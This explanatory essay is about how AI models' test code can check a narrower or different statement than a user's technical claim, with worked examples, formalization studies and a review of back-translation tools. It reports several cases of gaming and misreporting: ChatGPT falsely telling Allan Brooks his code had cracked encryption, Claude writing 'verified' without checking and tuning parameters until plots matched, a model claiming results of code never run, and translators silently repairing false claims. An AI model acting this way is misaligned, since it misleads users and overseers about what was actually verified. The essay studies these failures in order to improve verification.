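# When an assistant's test code checks something other than the user's claim

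## What happens between a user's claim and a passing test

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which produce text, and they can usually also write and run computer programs. When a user brings an assistant a technical claim, such as a formula, a faster algorithm or a conjecture about numbers, the assistant often writes a short program to test it, runs the program, reads the output and tells the user whether the claim held. These claims range from homework to supposed discoveries that no expert has looked at. Sometimes the program runs without errors and computes everything correctly, but the answer is still misleading because the program tested something easier or narrower than what the user asked.

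The assistant runs code instead of only reading the user's argument because mathematical prose is a poor guide to mathematical truth. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to AI tools for economic theorists, when machine-written mathematics fails, it is typically fluent and plausible but wrong, and model graders often reward it anyway. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, asked for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra. Model graders rewarded the resulting "proofs", while human graders gave them 0.0 and noted that the statement was false. In another problem, one half of an "if and only if" statement was false, and model graders took marks off solvers that had found the counterexample.

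Newer models still miss mistakes. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes a small trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 proofs that reviewers had faulted and 13 that they had called correct. A proof they had faulted scored worse than one they had called correct with probability 0.81; guessing would give 0.5. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI verifier that found a real mistake in each of eleven OpenAI research papers after OpenAI's internal models had overlooked them (the main conclusions survived correction). In a case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof of a conjecture, three further AI reviews found nothing, and OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify runs on language models, so machine review can work, but a user in a chat window can't easily tell whether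 a particular review would catch an error.

*Theorist Toolbox* calls for verification from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". A Python interpreter fits that description because its output doesn't depend on what anyone hoped for. But the assistant wrote the program, and running it shows only what that program computes, which may not be what the user asked.

### A false claim that passes

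Suppose a user writes that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 on. That sentence, in the user's words and with the user's "every", is the *claim*. The first few values look good: 41, 43, 47, 53, 61. The assistant writes this:

```python
from sympy import isprime

for n in range(40):
    assert isprime(n*n + n + 41), n
print("PASS: n^2 + n + 41 is prime for every n >= 0")
```

In Python, `range(40)` runs from 0 to 39. The formula gives a prime for all forty of these inputs, the last prime being 1601, so the program reaches its final line and prints PASS. But the claim is false, because at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41². The algebra shows why. Since n² + n is n(n + 1), the expression at n = 40 is 40 × 41 + 41, which is divisible by 41. The formula also fails at n = 41, where it gives 1763, which is 41 × 43.

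The *harness* is the whole test program, from its inputs to its printed result. The *tested statement* is the exact proposition that the code checks when it runs, which here is "n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 0, 1, …, 39". The program's last line prints a much broader claim, but the assistant wrote that sentence before any computation took place, and printing it doesn't test it. Comments and function names don't test anything either. The tested statement and the claim differ in *scope*, which is the range of cases, conditions and precision to which a result applies. The result is a *false pass*, meaning that the check passes although the claim is false.

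An accurate report of the same run would have been: "n² + n + 41 is prime for each n from 0 to 39. I didn't test any larger n, so your claim is still open." This is only slightly longer, and the user could see from it that n = 40 is the next value to test.

The opposite error, a *false failure*, occurs when a check fails although the claim is true. Suppose the user had claimed only that the first forty values are prime, which is true, and the assistant had written its own primality function. If that function divided each number by every prime up to 41 and rejected the number whenever a division left no remainder, it would reject 41, the value at n = 0, because 41 divides itself.

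### Where the question can change

The path runs from claim to tested statement, to code, to run, to report, and the question can change at every step.

A user's claim can change before anyone writes code, when the assistant decides what to check. "Every n" becomes "n below 40" because a loop has to stop. Sometimes a different problem replaces the original. Under eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, one commenter recalls having "solved" P versus NP, the open question of whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. The commenter had converted a hard logic problem into an easy one that wasn't equivalent, then was amazed at how easy it was to solve. The same mismatch can occur in a *formalization*, a claim rewritten in a language that a machine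 can check, such as Lean or Dafny, because the machine checks only the rewritten version.

Code can also test something other than what its author planned. Suppose the loop over n² + n + 41 now runs to a million, so that the scope looks generous, but the primality function saves time by dividing only by the primes below 41. The harness passes at every n, including 40, and would pass however far the loop ran. This is because whether a prime p divides n² + n + 41 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by p. If p is below 41, that remainder is between 0 and 39, and at each of those numbers the polynomial's value is a prime no smaller than 41, so p never divides it. Even if the comment above the function reads "check primality", the statement being tested is "no value has a prime factor below 41", which is true but of little use to the user. A *control case* is an input or altered claim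 whose right verdict the tester already knows. The input 1681, which is 41², would expose the fault because the function returns "prime" for it.

The harness also contains an *expected value*, the answer that counts as right. Testers call its source the *oracle*. For the polynomial, the expected value is "prime" at each n. For a numerical claim, the assistant has to get a number from somewhere, and if that number depends on the formula under test, the values can match whether or not the claim is true. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) gives an example from research. Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. At one point the model's code computed a result by multiplying a quantity by a correction factor. With the factor at 1, the result equals that quantity by arithmetic, so their agreement was not evidence about the physics. This is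 a *trivial pass*, one that would have occurred whether or not the claim was true. Schwartz also caught the model adjusting parameters until its plots matched, which is another way to produce a trivial pass.

A crash during the run is easy to see, but a clean finish shows only that the program can run. *RePro* (2026), on the automatic rewriting of mathematics benchmarks, shows one generated program that stops with a "math domain error" and another that runs normally and returns a wrong answer. The program may also never have been run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) collects cases in which models reported results of computations they had never executed. One of them, ClimateGPT-70B, produced an invented grading harness and a claimed result of 1.5 × 10⁶. When the researchers ran the model's own program,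 it returned the correct value, 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the claimed result was too large by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

The assistant's report to the user is the last place where the question can change, and often the only part the user reads. For example, the assistant finds that forty values passed and writes "verified". Schwartz found that Claude would write "verified" without having checked, and that getting an honest check took repeated, pointed questions. A user who doesn't know the subject may never think to ask those questions.

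### How much a pass is worth

Some passing tests are good evidence, and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo offers a way to tell which. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis H. The first, S1, is that H agrees with the data, meaning that it passes the test. The second, S2, is that H would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Mayo calls this probability severity. It measures how well the test has probed H, not how probable H is. A sincere attempt to find flaws doesn't suffice if the method had little chance of finding them. In a seminar, Mayo (2024) said that a claim has evidence only to the extent that it passes a test that would probably have found it flawed, "just if it is". Because of that last phrase, a harness that rejects true claims as readily as false ones also fails the requirement.

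Mayo writes about statistical inference, where the data involve chance, but a loop from 0 to 39 involves none. If the harness instead drew n at random from 0 to 99, 86 of the hundred possible values of the polynomial would be prime, so a test with one draw would pass 86% of the time even though the claim is false. Ten independent draws would all give primes with probability 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%, so they would expose the false claim about 78% of the time. The original loop could never expose it, though running the loop one step further, to n = 40, always would. When nothing is random, applying S2 in practice means asking how the claim could be false and which of those ways would have made this harness fail.

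Forty numbers of that size, picked at random, would almost never all be prime, so the run is excellent evidence that the polynomial is unusual. It isn't much evidence that the polynomial gives a prime for every n. Mayo discusses the mistake of inferring the second claim from the first with an example about swans. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it does almost nothing to establish that 90% of swans are white, because it is consistent with nearly all the other percentages. Likewise, the forty primes all but rule out the hypothesis that the formula yields primes no more often than chance, but they are consistent with every hypothesis on which the primes run out later.

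Many Bayesians reject the requirement because they hold that evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under the rival hypotheses, so the test's severity is irrelevant once the data are in. This disagreement matters less for a pass-or-fail harness than it does in statistics. If a true claim always passes, the Bayes factor for the claim against its negation is 1 divided by the probability that the harness passes when the claim is false. That ratio is large when severity is high, and it is 1, meaning the pass is no evidence, when the harness would have passed whether or not the claim was true. Bayesians and Mayo still disagree about where that probability comes from, since Bayesians weight the different ways the claim could be false by their prior plausibility and Mayo does not.

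### The Allan Brooks conversations

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who had not finished high school, spent some 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT about a theory in which numbers change over time. According to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation of the transcript, he wanted proof, and the chatbot ran simulations for him, including an attempt to crack industry-standard encryption, which it told him had worked. ChatGPT wrote real programs at first, but when those made little headway, it falsely reported success. The mathematician Terence Tao, who was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs, told the reporters that a model writing verification code will often take "the path of least resistance and just cheat".

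Brooks was in no position to notice. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that he ran code in Google Colab, a service for running Python in a browser, and had no idea what it was doing. On 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the filing in his lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces the reply, in which the chatbot cited the code as evidence that it was not. It said that Brooks had built systems that "operate in real code", that he had cracked 1024-bit keys, and that he wouldn't be debugging syntax with a mere storytelling engine. S2 is relevant to that last point, because programs for both true and empty theories can have syntax errors and keep an old laptop busy for hours.

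Two days later Brooks was telling cryptography experts that his system had breached standardized post-quantum algorithms, which are newer designs meant to withstand quantum computers. This was a bigger claim than the earlier one about 1024-bit keys, which usually belong to older systems such as RSA. An RSA claim would have been easy to test severely. The public key contains the product of two secret primes, so a stranger can generate a key, ask for the primes and multiply them to check the answer. According to Milton, one expert who answered Brooks sent him puzzles to crack and then stopped responding. Brooks gave up the theory on 24 May, after he described it in neutral terms to Google's Gemini, which put the odds of such a discovery near zero.

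## Writing down the exact statement before writing code

Within two days, Allan Brooks's claim about encryption grew from 1024-bit keys to post-quantum algorithms. A successful test of the first claim would have been no evidence for the second. If the assistant writes out the full claim before writing any code, it and the user can compare the code with a fixed statement and are more likely to notice such a change.

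Suppose a user writes that there is always a prime between a number and its double. Chebyshev proved the exact version of this claim in the 1850s: for every integer n > 1, there is a prime p with n < p < 2n. To write that version, the assistant has to make several decisions. The objects are integers, and the hypothesis n > 1 is necessary because no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2. If the upper bound were p ≤ 2n, the case n = 1 could stay, since p = 2 would qualify. If the lower bound were n ≤ p, every prime n would pass with p = n. If 1.2n replaced 2n, the claim would fail at n = 24, because 25, 26, 27 and 28 are all composite, though it would hold from n = 25 on.

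The *quantifiers* are the phrases "for every n" and "there is a p". Because "for every n" comes first, p can depend on n. In the opposite order, the statement would require a single prime that lies between n and 2n for every n, and no such prime exists.

In Python, `range(n + 1, 2*n)` runs from n + 1 to 2n − 1, which matches the two strict inequalities, while `range(n, 2*n)` lets a prime n count as its own p. Before coding, the assistant can write down that the claim covers every integer n > 1 and that the program will test n from 2 to 100,000.

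### What a finite run can settle

Once the claim is in this form, its type determines how much any program could establish.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a finite run can do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit example | 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ | Settle it |
| Bounded "for all" | Every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is a sum of two primes | Settle it by trying every case |
| Unbounded "for all" | Every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes | Refute it, but not prove it |
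| Asymptotic running time | The algorithm's running time grows no faster than n log n | Neither prove nor refute it |
| Claim about nature | This alloy has no electrical resistance at 20 °C | Test only the model in the code |
| Novelty | Nobody has proved this before | Nothing |

An explicit example can also settle a much larger question. Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power, and the first line of the table is a counterexample. The recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is also an explicit example.

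A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out that a program can confirm an object that someone exhibits, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. An earlier benchmark relied on such checks, and its makers estimated that 10–40% of its problems had no solution to find. This limits refutation as well. The claim about primes between n and 2n is easy to refute if it is false, because each n has only finitely many candidates for p. But if a search up to a billion found no suitable pair for some even number, that wouldn't refute the claim that every even number is the difference of two primes, because the right pair might still lie beyond a billion.

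A numerical equation can look like an explicit example without being one. If the program finds that two decimal expansions agree to many digits, it has not shown that the numbers are equal. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the benchmark HorizonMath accepts formulas on this kind of evidence, and that its makers call these formulas conjectures until someone proves them.

Timings can't prove or refute the claim that an algorithm takes O(n log n) time. The claim means that there are constants C and n₀ such that the algorithm needs at most C·n·log n steps for every n ≥ n₀. Any finite set of timings fits this definition if C is large enough, and the times may grow faster beyond the largest input measured. A program can settle a narrower claim, which may be all the user needs, such as that the new algorithm ran faster than the library's own sort on these particular lists on this computer.

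A simulation of the alloy computes what follows from the equations and numbers its author entered. If those describe the alloy incorrectly, the program can pass even though the real metal has ordinary electrical resistance.

Checking a proof can't show whether the result is new, because that depends on the existing literature. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem number 333, which he believed was the first that a model had solved alone. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

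### Paraphrases that change the claim

The written statement can itself be wrong. Some common mistakes make it stronger than the claim and others make it weaker, so the assistant can ask which one implies the other. A proof of the written statement proves the claim only if the written statement implies the claim, and a counterexample to the written statement refutes the claim only if the claim implies the written statement.

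- Dropping a hypothesis makes the statement broader, so it can fail although the claim is true. Here it fails at p = a = 3, because 3 doesn't divide 3² − 1 = 8.
  - Claim: if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then p divides aᵖ⁻¹ − 1.
  - Tested: if p is prime, then p divides aᵖ⁻¹ − 1.
- Turning "for all" into "there is" leaves almost nothing to test, and a program with one hand-picked input does exactly this.
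  - Claim: the function sorts every list correctly.
  - Tested: there is a list, [3, 1, 2], that the function sorts correctly.
- Swapping quantifiers can make a statement trivial. In this example C can simply be the error on the input in question.
  - Claim: there is a number C such that, for every input, the error is at most C.
  - Tested: for every input, there is a number C such that the error is at most C.
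- Testing the converse can hide a false claim behind a true theorem. The tested statement below is a case of Fermat's little theorem and always passes, while the claim fails at n = 341, which is 11 × 31.
  - Claim: if n > 1 and n divides 2ⁿ − 2, then n is prime.
  - Tested: if n is prime, then n divides 2ⁿ − 2.
- Substituting the average for the worst case hides the bad inputs. A quicksort that always splits the list around its first element needs about 11,000 comparisons on average for 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 if the items are already in order.
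  - Claim: this quicksort never needs more than 20,000 comparisons for 1,000 items.
  - Tested: on random lists of 1,000 items, it needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons on average.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, study such changes in statements that AI systems translate into Lean. In a pilot study, they found that 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis had changed the meaning in some way. Their main example is the extreme value theorem, which textbooks often state as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. For a nonempty compact set K and a function f that is continuous on K, the faithful version is:

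- There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Here one point x has to beat or equal all the others. Swapping the quantifiers gives:

- For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Now x may depend on y, so taking x = y reduces the inequality to f(y) ≤ f(y). That is true of any function on any set, even one that is not continuous or has no maximum. Lean accepts the swapped version and a prover can prove it, so neither step shows that the statement is no longer the intended theorem.

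The faithful version also states that K is nonempty, which the English sentence leaves out. Without that hypothesis the statement is false, because the empty set has no x to choose. Mathematicians omit it when they write for each other, so translating their sentence word for word would produce a false statement.

Even if the quantifiers are right, a numerical harness for this theorem has a further problem, because it checks for a maximum on a grid of points and the claim is about an interval. Suppose it evaluates f at 999 evenly spaced points and checks that one of the values is at least as large as all the rest. This check always passes, because any finite list of numbers has a largest member. It would pass even for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1, where f has no maximum, because the largest value on the grid is 0.999.

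The written statement can also cover a smaller domain than the original claim, even when the logic is the same. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reviewed 488 competition problems used to test automated provers and found that the formal and ordinary-language statements disagreed for more than half of them. Some formal statements left out part of the question or added an assumption that made the problem easier. Others covered only non-negative real numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

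A model asked to check whether two statements match can miss many mismatches. Ospanov and colleagues had people review translations from a system called Herald. The automated judge had approved about 97% of its translations, but the human reviewers approved only about 66%. In Mohammad and Sheikh's tests, a frontier model acting as judge caught 63% of the altered statements when they set it so that it wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. Newer models may well do better.

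### When the assistant repairs the claim

Sometimes an assistant corrects a mistake in the user's claim while paraphrasing it, and tests the corrected claim without mentioning the change. It then tells the user that the claim passed, although what the user wrote is false.

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, measured how often their tool checked something other than what a student wrote. The tool translates each step of a student's linear-algebra proof into Lean, checks it, and shows the student in ordinary language what it checked. Experts compared the steps from 23 study sessions with their translations. They found that the tool had unfaithfully translated about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but about 19% of incorrect steps (22 of 117), where students most needed an accurate translation.

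One common cause, with 12 cases, was a loop that retried until the code compiled. For example, a student might leave out a transpose, which turns a matrix's rows into columns, and end up multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such an expression as malformed before anyone tries to prove anything about it. The translator then revised the statement until Lean accepted it, which fixed the student's mistake, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. In the other main group of cases, the student wrote something vague or trivial and the translator turned it into a stronger claim than the student intended.

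The same loop is easy to fall into with Python. NumPy, the usual library for numerical arrays, also raises an error when matrix sizes don't match. An assistant trying to get a program to run can add `.T`, which transposes a matrix, and run it again. After that, nothing in the output shows that the user's formula didn't make sense.

Students often caught these repairs because they could see the tool's version of the step. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 revisions a student found the mistake by noticing that the translation differed from what they had written. Guo and colleagues also saw three cases in which a student missed the change, usually when the tool had marked the step green, because students looked first at the steps with error messages. A user who sees PASS at the end of a program's output has the same reason not to look further. Showing the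 exact statement helps most if the user sees it before the result, and translating the finished code back into words gives the user a second chance to catch a change.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for silent repair directly in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that experts had found free of errors, altered each one to make it false, and had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. If an automatic prover could prove the translation of a false step, the system had repaired it. All four specialised translators often repaired false steps, and those that were better at translating correct steps did so more often. Training that rewards provable statements would produce this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired false steps much less often. But their only task was to translate, whereas an assistant in a chat also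 has to produce a program that runs.

One of the repairs is hard to spot. A correct step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 contained the value 45, and the researchers changed it to 51, which made the step false. The translator Kimina kept the 51 but declared x to be a natural number, though it had used a real number for the correct version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis can never hold, and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one.

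Correcting a claim is useful if the assistant tells the user about it. Someone who writes that the derivative of x³ is 3x almost certainly means 3x². A helpful assistant reports that the formula as written fails at x = 2, where it gives 6 instead of 12, and that the corrected formula passes.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 700 problems then listed there as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them addressed the problem Erdős had intended, and 8 of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature.

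Most of the misreadings came from definitions. Nobody had given the agent the conventions from Bloom's site, so it confused different accepted meanings of the same term, such as two operations called "convolution" and a strong and a weak sense of "complete". In other cases someone had miscopied the problem or left something out. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's paper accurately, but his wording was flawed, and the agent correctly solved a nontrivial problem that he hadn't meant to pose. The researchers learned this only from outside experts. They add that formal verification can't help with any of these errors, because it takes the statement as given.

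It doesn't follow that the agent misread four problems in five. A misreading often makes a problem easier, and an agent solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so misread problems pile up among the correct answers. I would expect the same with test programs,

 since a reading that is easy to code and easy to satisfy is the one most likely to end in a report of success.

Erdős problem 124 shows how much one missing condition can matter. Choose some whole numbers, each at least 3, as bases, such that the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases d is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements, sets out two versions of the question:

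- In the easier version, the question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. The power d⁰ = 1 is available for every base.
- In the harder version, only the powers from dᵏ upwards are available, for some k of at least 1, and the bases have no common factor.

The easier version follows from applying Brown's criterion to the list of all available powers in increasing order, with repeats. If the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of the terms before it by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list. For a base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So a term x never exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by more than 1, as the criterion requires.

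Without the power d⁰, this argument fails at the first step. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum of distinct terms gives 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Every sufficiently large integer might still be such a sum, but proving that requires a different argument.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, which proved the easier version and checked the proof in Lean within hours. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion thread about the result, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom then explained that Erdős had posed the easier version in two problem collections in 1997, but that his original 1996 paper with three colleagues has the harder one. The new proof did not appear to address the harder version. Terence Tao, quoted in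 Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, attributed the difference to Erdős having "omitted a key hypothesis". Bloom thought that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation. Aristotle's proof was correct, and its Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997.

### Literal wording or intended meaning

There is a good case for testing the user's literal words, because the user will repeat them to other people and should know if they are false. An assistant that tests what it thinks the user meant is guessing, and the guess can drift towards whatever version passes, which silently repairs the claim.

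But a literal reading can produce an unhelpful verdict. A user who asks about the extreme value theorem learns little from hearing that it fails on the empty set. Tao noted that the original wording of Erdős problem 728 similarly allowed some unwanted trivial solutions. In such cases the assistant can report the literal verdict in one sentence, state the missing condition it is adding, and test the amended claim as a second statement.

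When a problem on his site contained several possible questions, Bloom chose one for the benchmark that seemed to capture the problem's spirit. Adamczewski and Bloom write that this was usually the hardest question. Testing the hardest version is a sensible default for an assistant too, because it guards against an easy pass. It is less safe when the test fails, since a weaker reading may still be true.

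Often the assistant doesn't have to choose one reading of a claim. The answer to Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. A set's density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to the set. If the share keeps fluctuating and has no limit, the upper density describes its long-run highs and the lower density its long-run lows. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the question for lower density is still open. A single verdict of "solved" or "false" would have left out most of this result. When there are only a few readings and each takes seconds to run, the assistant should test them all and give a verdict for each. If the verdicts agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter, and the assistant doesn't need to interrupt the user.

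The assistant should ask first when only the user can know the answer, such as when the claim uses a term they invented, or when each reading would take hours to test. A general request to clarify the claim does little to help someone who doesn't know which details matter. A specific case is easier to judge, even without the technical vocabulary. For the quicksort claim, the assistant could ask, "If the list is already in order, this method needs 499,500 comparisons. Does that count against your claim?"

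## Comparing the test code with the statement

Suppose a user claims that a function they have written, `my_sort`, correctly sorts every list of integers. The assistant writes that statement down and then produces this harness:

```python
import random

for _ in range(1000):
    xs = [random.randint(-100, 100) for _ in range(random.randint(0, 20))]
    out = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:])), xs
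print("PASS: my_sort sorts every list")
```

The code checks that the output is in order, but not that it contains the same items as the input. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass all 1,000 rounds, because an empty list has no neighbouring items in the wrong order.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, apply the same example to formal specifications. A verifier such as Dafny can prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input. But if the specification only requires the output to be in order, Dafny will also verify the program that returns an empty list.

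Some obvious fixes to the harness also miss errors. If the harness also compares the lengths of the two lists, a function that returns only zeros still passes. If it compares `set(out)` with `set(xs)` as well, a function that turns [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2] still passes. The check `Counter(out) == Counter(xs)` catches any change in how often an item occurs, as long as the harness copies `xs` before the call and compares the output with the copy. Otherwise a function could empty the list in place, return it and pass.

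### Reading the code and the statement side by side

The simplest way to find such a gap is to split the statement into parts and look for the code that tests each one.

| Part of the statement | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| For every list of integers | Draws 1,000 random lists of at most 20 integers from −100 to 100 |
| The output has the same items as the input | Nothing |
| The output is in order | Compares each item with the next |

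It also helps to match each line of the code to a part of the statement. A line with no match may narrow the claim or add a requirement to it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a similar automated check that compares clauses in both directions.

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an extra line that matters. An exam problem gives an equation about a sequence and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that its terms rise by a constant amount. One machine translation into Lean listed this property among the assumptions, so the conclusion followed immediately. A Python harness has the same flaw if it skips every input for which the claim fails and tests only the rest.

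Models also judge translations better when they check each part separately. Yu and colleagues built a tool called LeanScorer, which splits a problem into its premises and conclusions, rates the translation of each, and rejects the whole translation if any part has a major inconsistency. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) compared LeanScorer and a single overall judgement by the same model against human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, LeanScorer scored 0.766 and the overall judgement scored 0.603.

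In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested LeanScorer and direct judgement with GPT-5.5 on three collections of Lean statements. LeanScorer, the more careful method, accepted somewhat fewer wrong statements, but it rejected between 28% and 54% of the correct ones, compared with 8% to 18% for direct judgement.

For ordinary Python, the evidence on direct reading is discouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to review finished changes to real Python projects. Half of the changes were wrong, and the reviewers gave the right verdict only 53% of the time, even though they could write and run tests. The set was hard because another run of the same model or a different model had submitted every wrong change as complete, and judging a whole change is harder than reading a 20-line harness. However, the three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82%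 of their own wrong changes but only 37–52% of other models' wrong changes, so an assistant is a poor sole reviewer of its own harness.

### A description from a reader who has not seen the claim

Someone who has just read "sorts every list" expects to find a sorting test, and is likely to see one. Amster and colleagues think that models have this problem too, and that telling a model to ignore its expectations is unreliable. Their tool, claimcheck, withholds the claim instead. It works in two steps:

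1. One model reads the formal specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. It never sees the user's requirement.
2. A second model compares that description with the requirement and decides whether they express the same guarantee. It never sees the specification.

In *blind back-translation*, one model describes a specification in English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The specification had the right general form but one wrong index, and the first model wrote that the result contained "all elements except the last one". The second model could then find the mistake by comparing two English sentences. In Python, the same mistake would be writing `xs[:-1]` instead of `xs[1:]`.

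To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal version, each labeled as matching or not. Of the formal versions, 362 are Dafny contracts, which state what a function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its output. The others are statements of competition problems in Lean and two similar systems, Isabelle and Rocq. Most of the mismatched pairs were made by deliberately breaking a correct pair, such as by negating the statement or changing a number. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still pass Dafny's verifier.

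A judge could score well on pairs made this way just by rejecting anything that looked edited. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 controls, which are edited versions that still match the requirement. Some contain a double negation or an added condition that is always true. For Dafny and Lean, they kept a control only if the system could prove it equivalent to the original.

They report *macro recall*, which is the average of two percentages: the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its macro recall is 50. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

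| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One direct judgement, with lists of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's judge has the same lists. Claimcheck gains 4.2 to 6.0 points over that row, about half of its gain over the plain judgement. Most of the gain comes from accepting more of the pairs that match. In Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the mismatched pairs, while the direct judgement with the lists rejected 95.9%, so the direct judgement was the better choice there for someone who mainly wanted to avoid false passes.

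A describer that has seen the requirement tends to report that the specification meets it. When Amster and colleagues let the describer see the requirement, the share of mismatches that the tool caught, which matters most here, fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The share of good pairs that it accepted stayed the same or rose, so macro recall, which averages the two shares, fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points.

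The requirement can also leak in by accident. An early version of claimcheck gave both models the name of each pair, and some names showed how the pair had been made, for example by including the word "control". The researchers removed the names and discarded those results. Python harnesses often leak the claim in similar ways. The function name `my_sort` and the line that prints "PASS: my_sort sorts every list" reveal the claim, so the assistant should rename the function and delete the comments and printed messages before it asks for a description. Mei and Douglas hide the comments from their describer for the same reason.

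With those removed, an accurate description of the harness above is: "It generates 1,000 random lists of up to 20 integers, passes each to a function, and checks that no item in the result is larger than the item after it." Anyone who compares this with "sorts every list of integers" may well notice that something is missing.

*Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) shows the method in actual research use.

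One paper's author had a model translate the main theorem into Isabelle before any other work began, then froze the translation so that the model couldn't later make it easier. Other model instances, without access to the original manuscript, translated the Isabelle version back into English. The author did this twice, independently, and published the original, the code and the back-translations together so that readers could compare them.

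### Evidence against the round trip

The benefit of blind back-translation depends heavily on which model is the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other models. The two weaker ones gained between 6 and 28 points over a direct judgement. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored 91.4 to 94.8 with a direct judgement, and back-translation left it within a point of its score with the lists alone. In these runs the judge also saw the specification. That variant had done worse than the fully blind one with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the fully blind version might have done a little better here. Still, a user with a frontier model may gain very little from the extra step.

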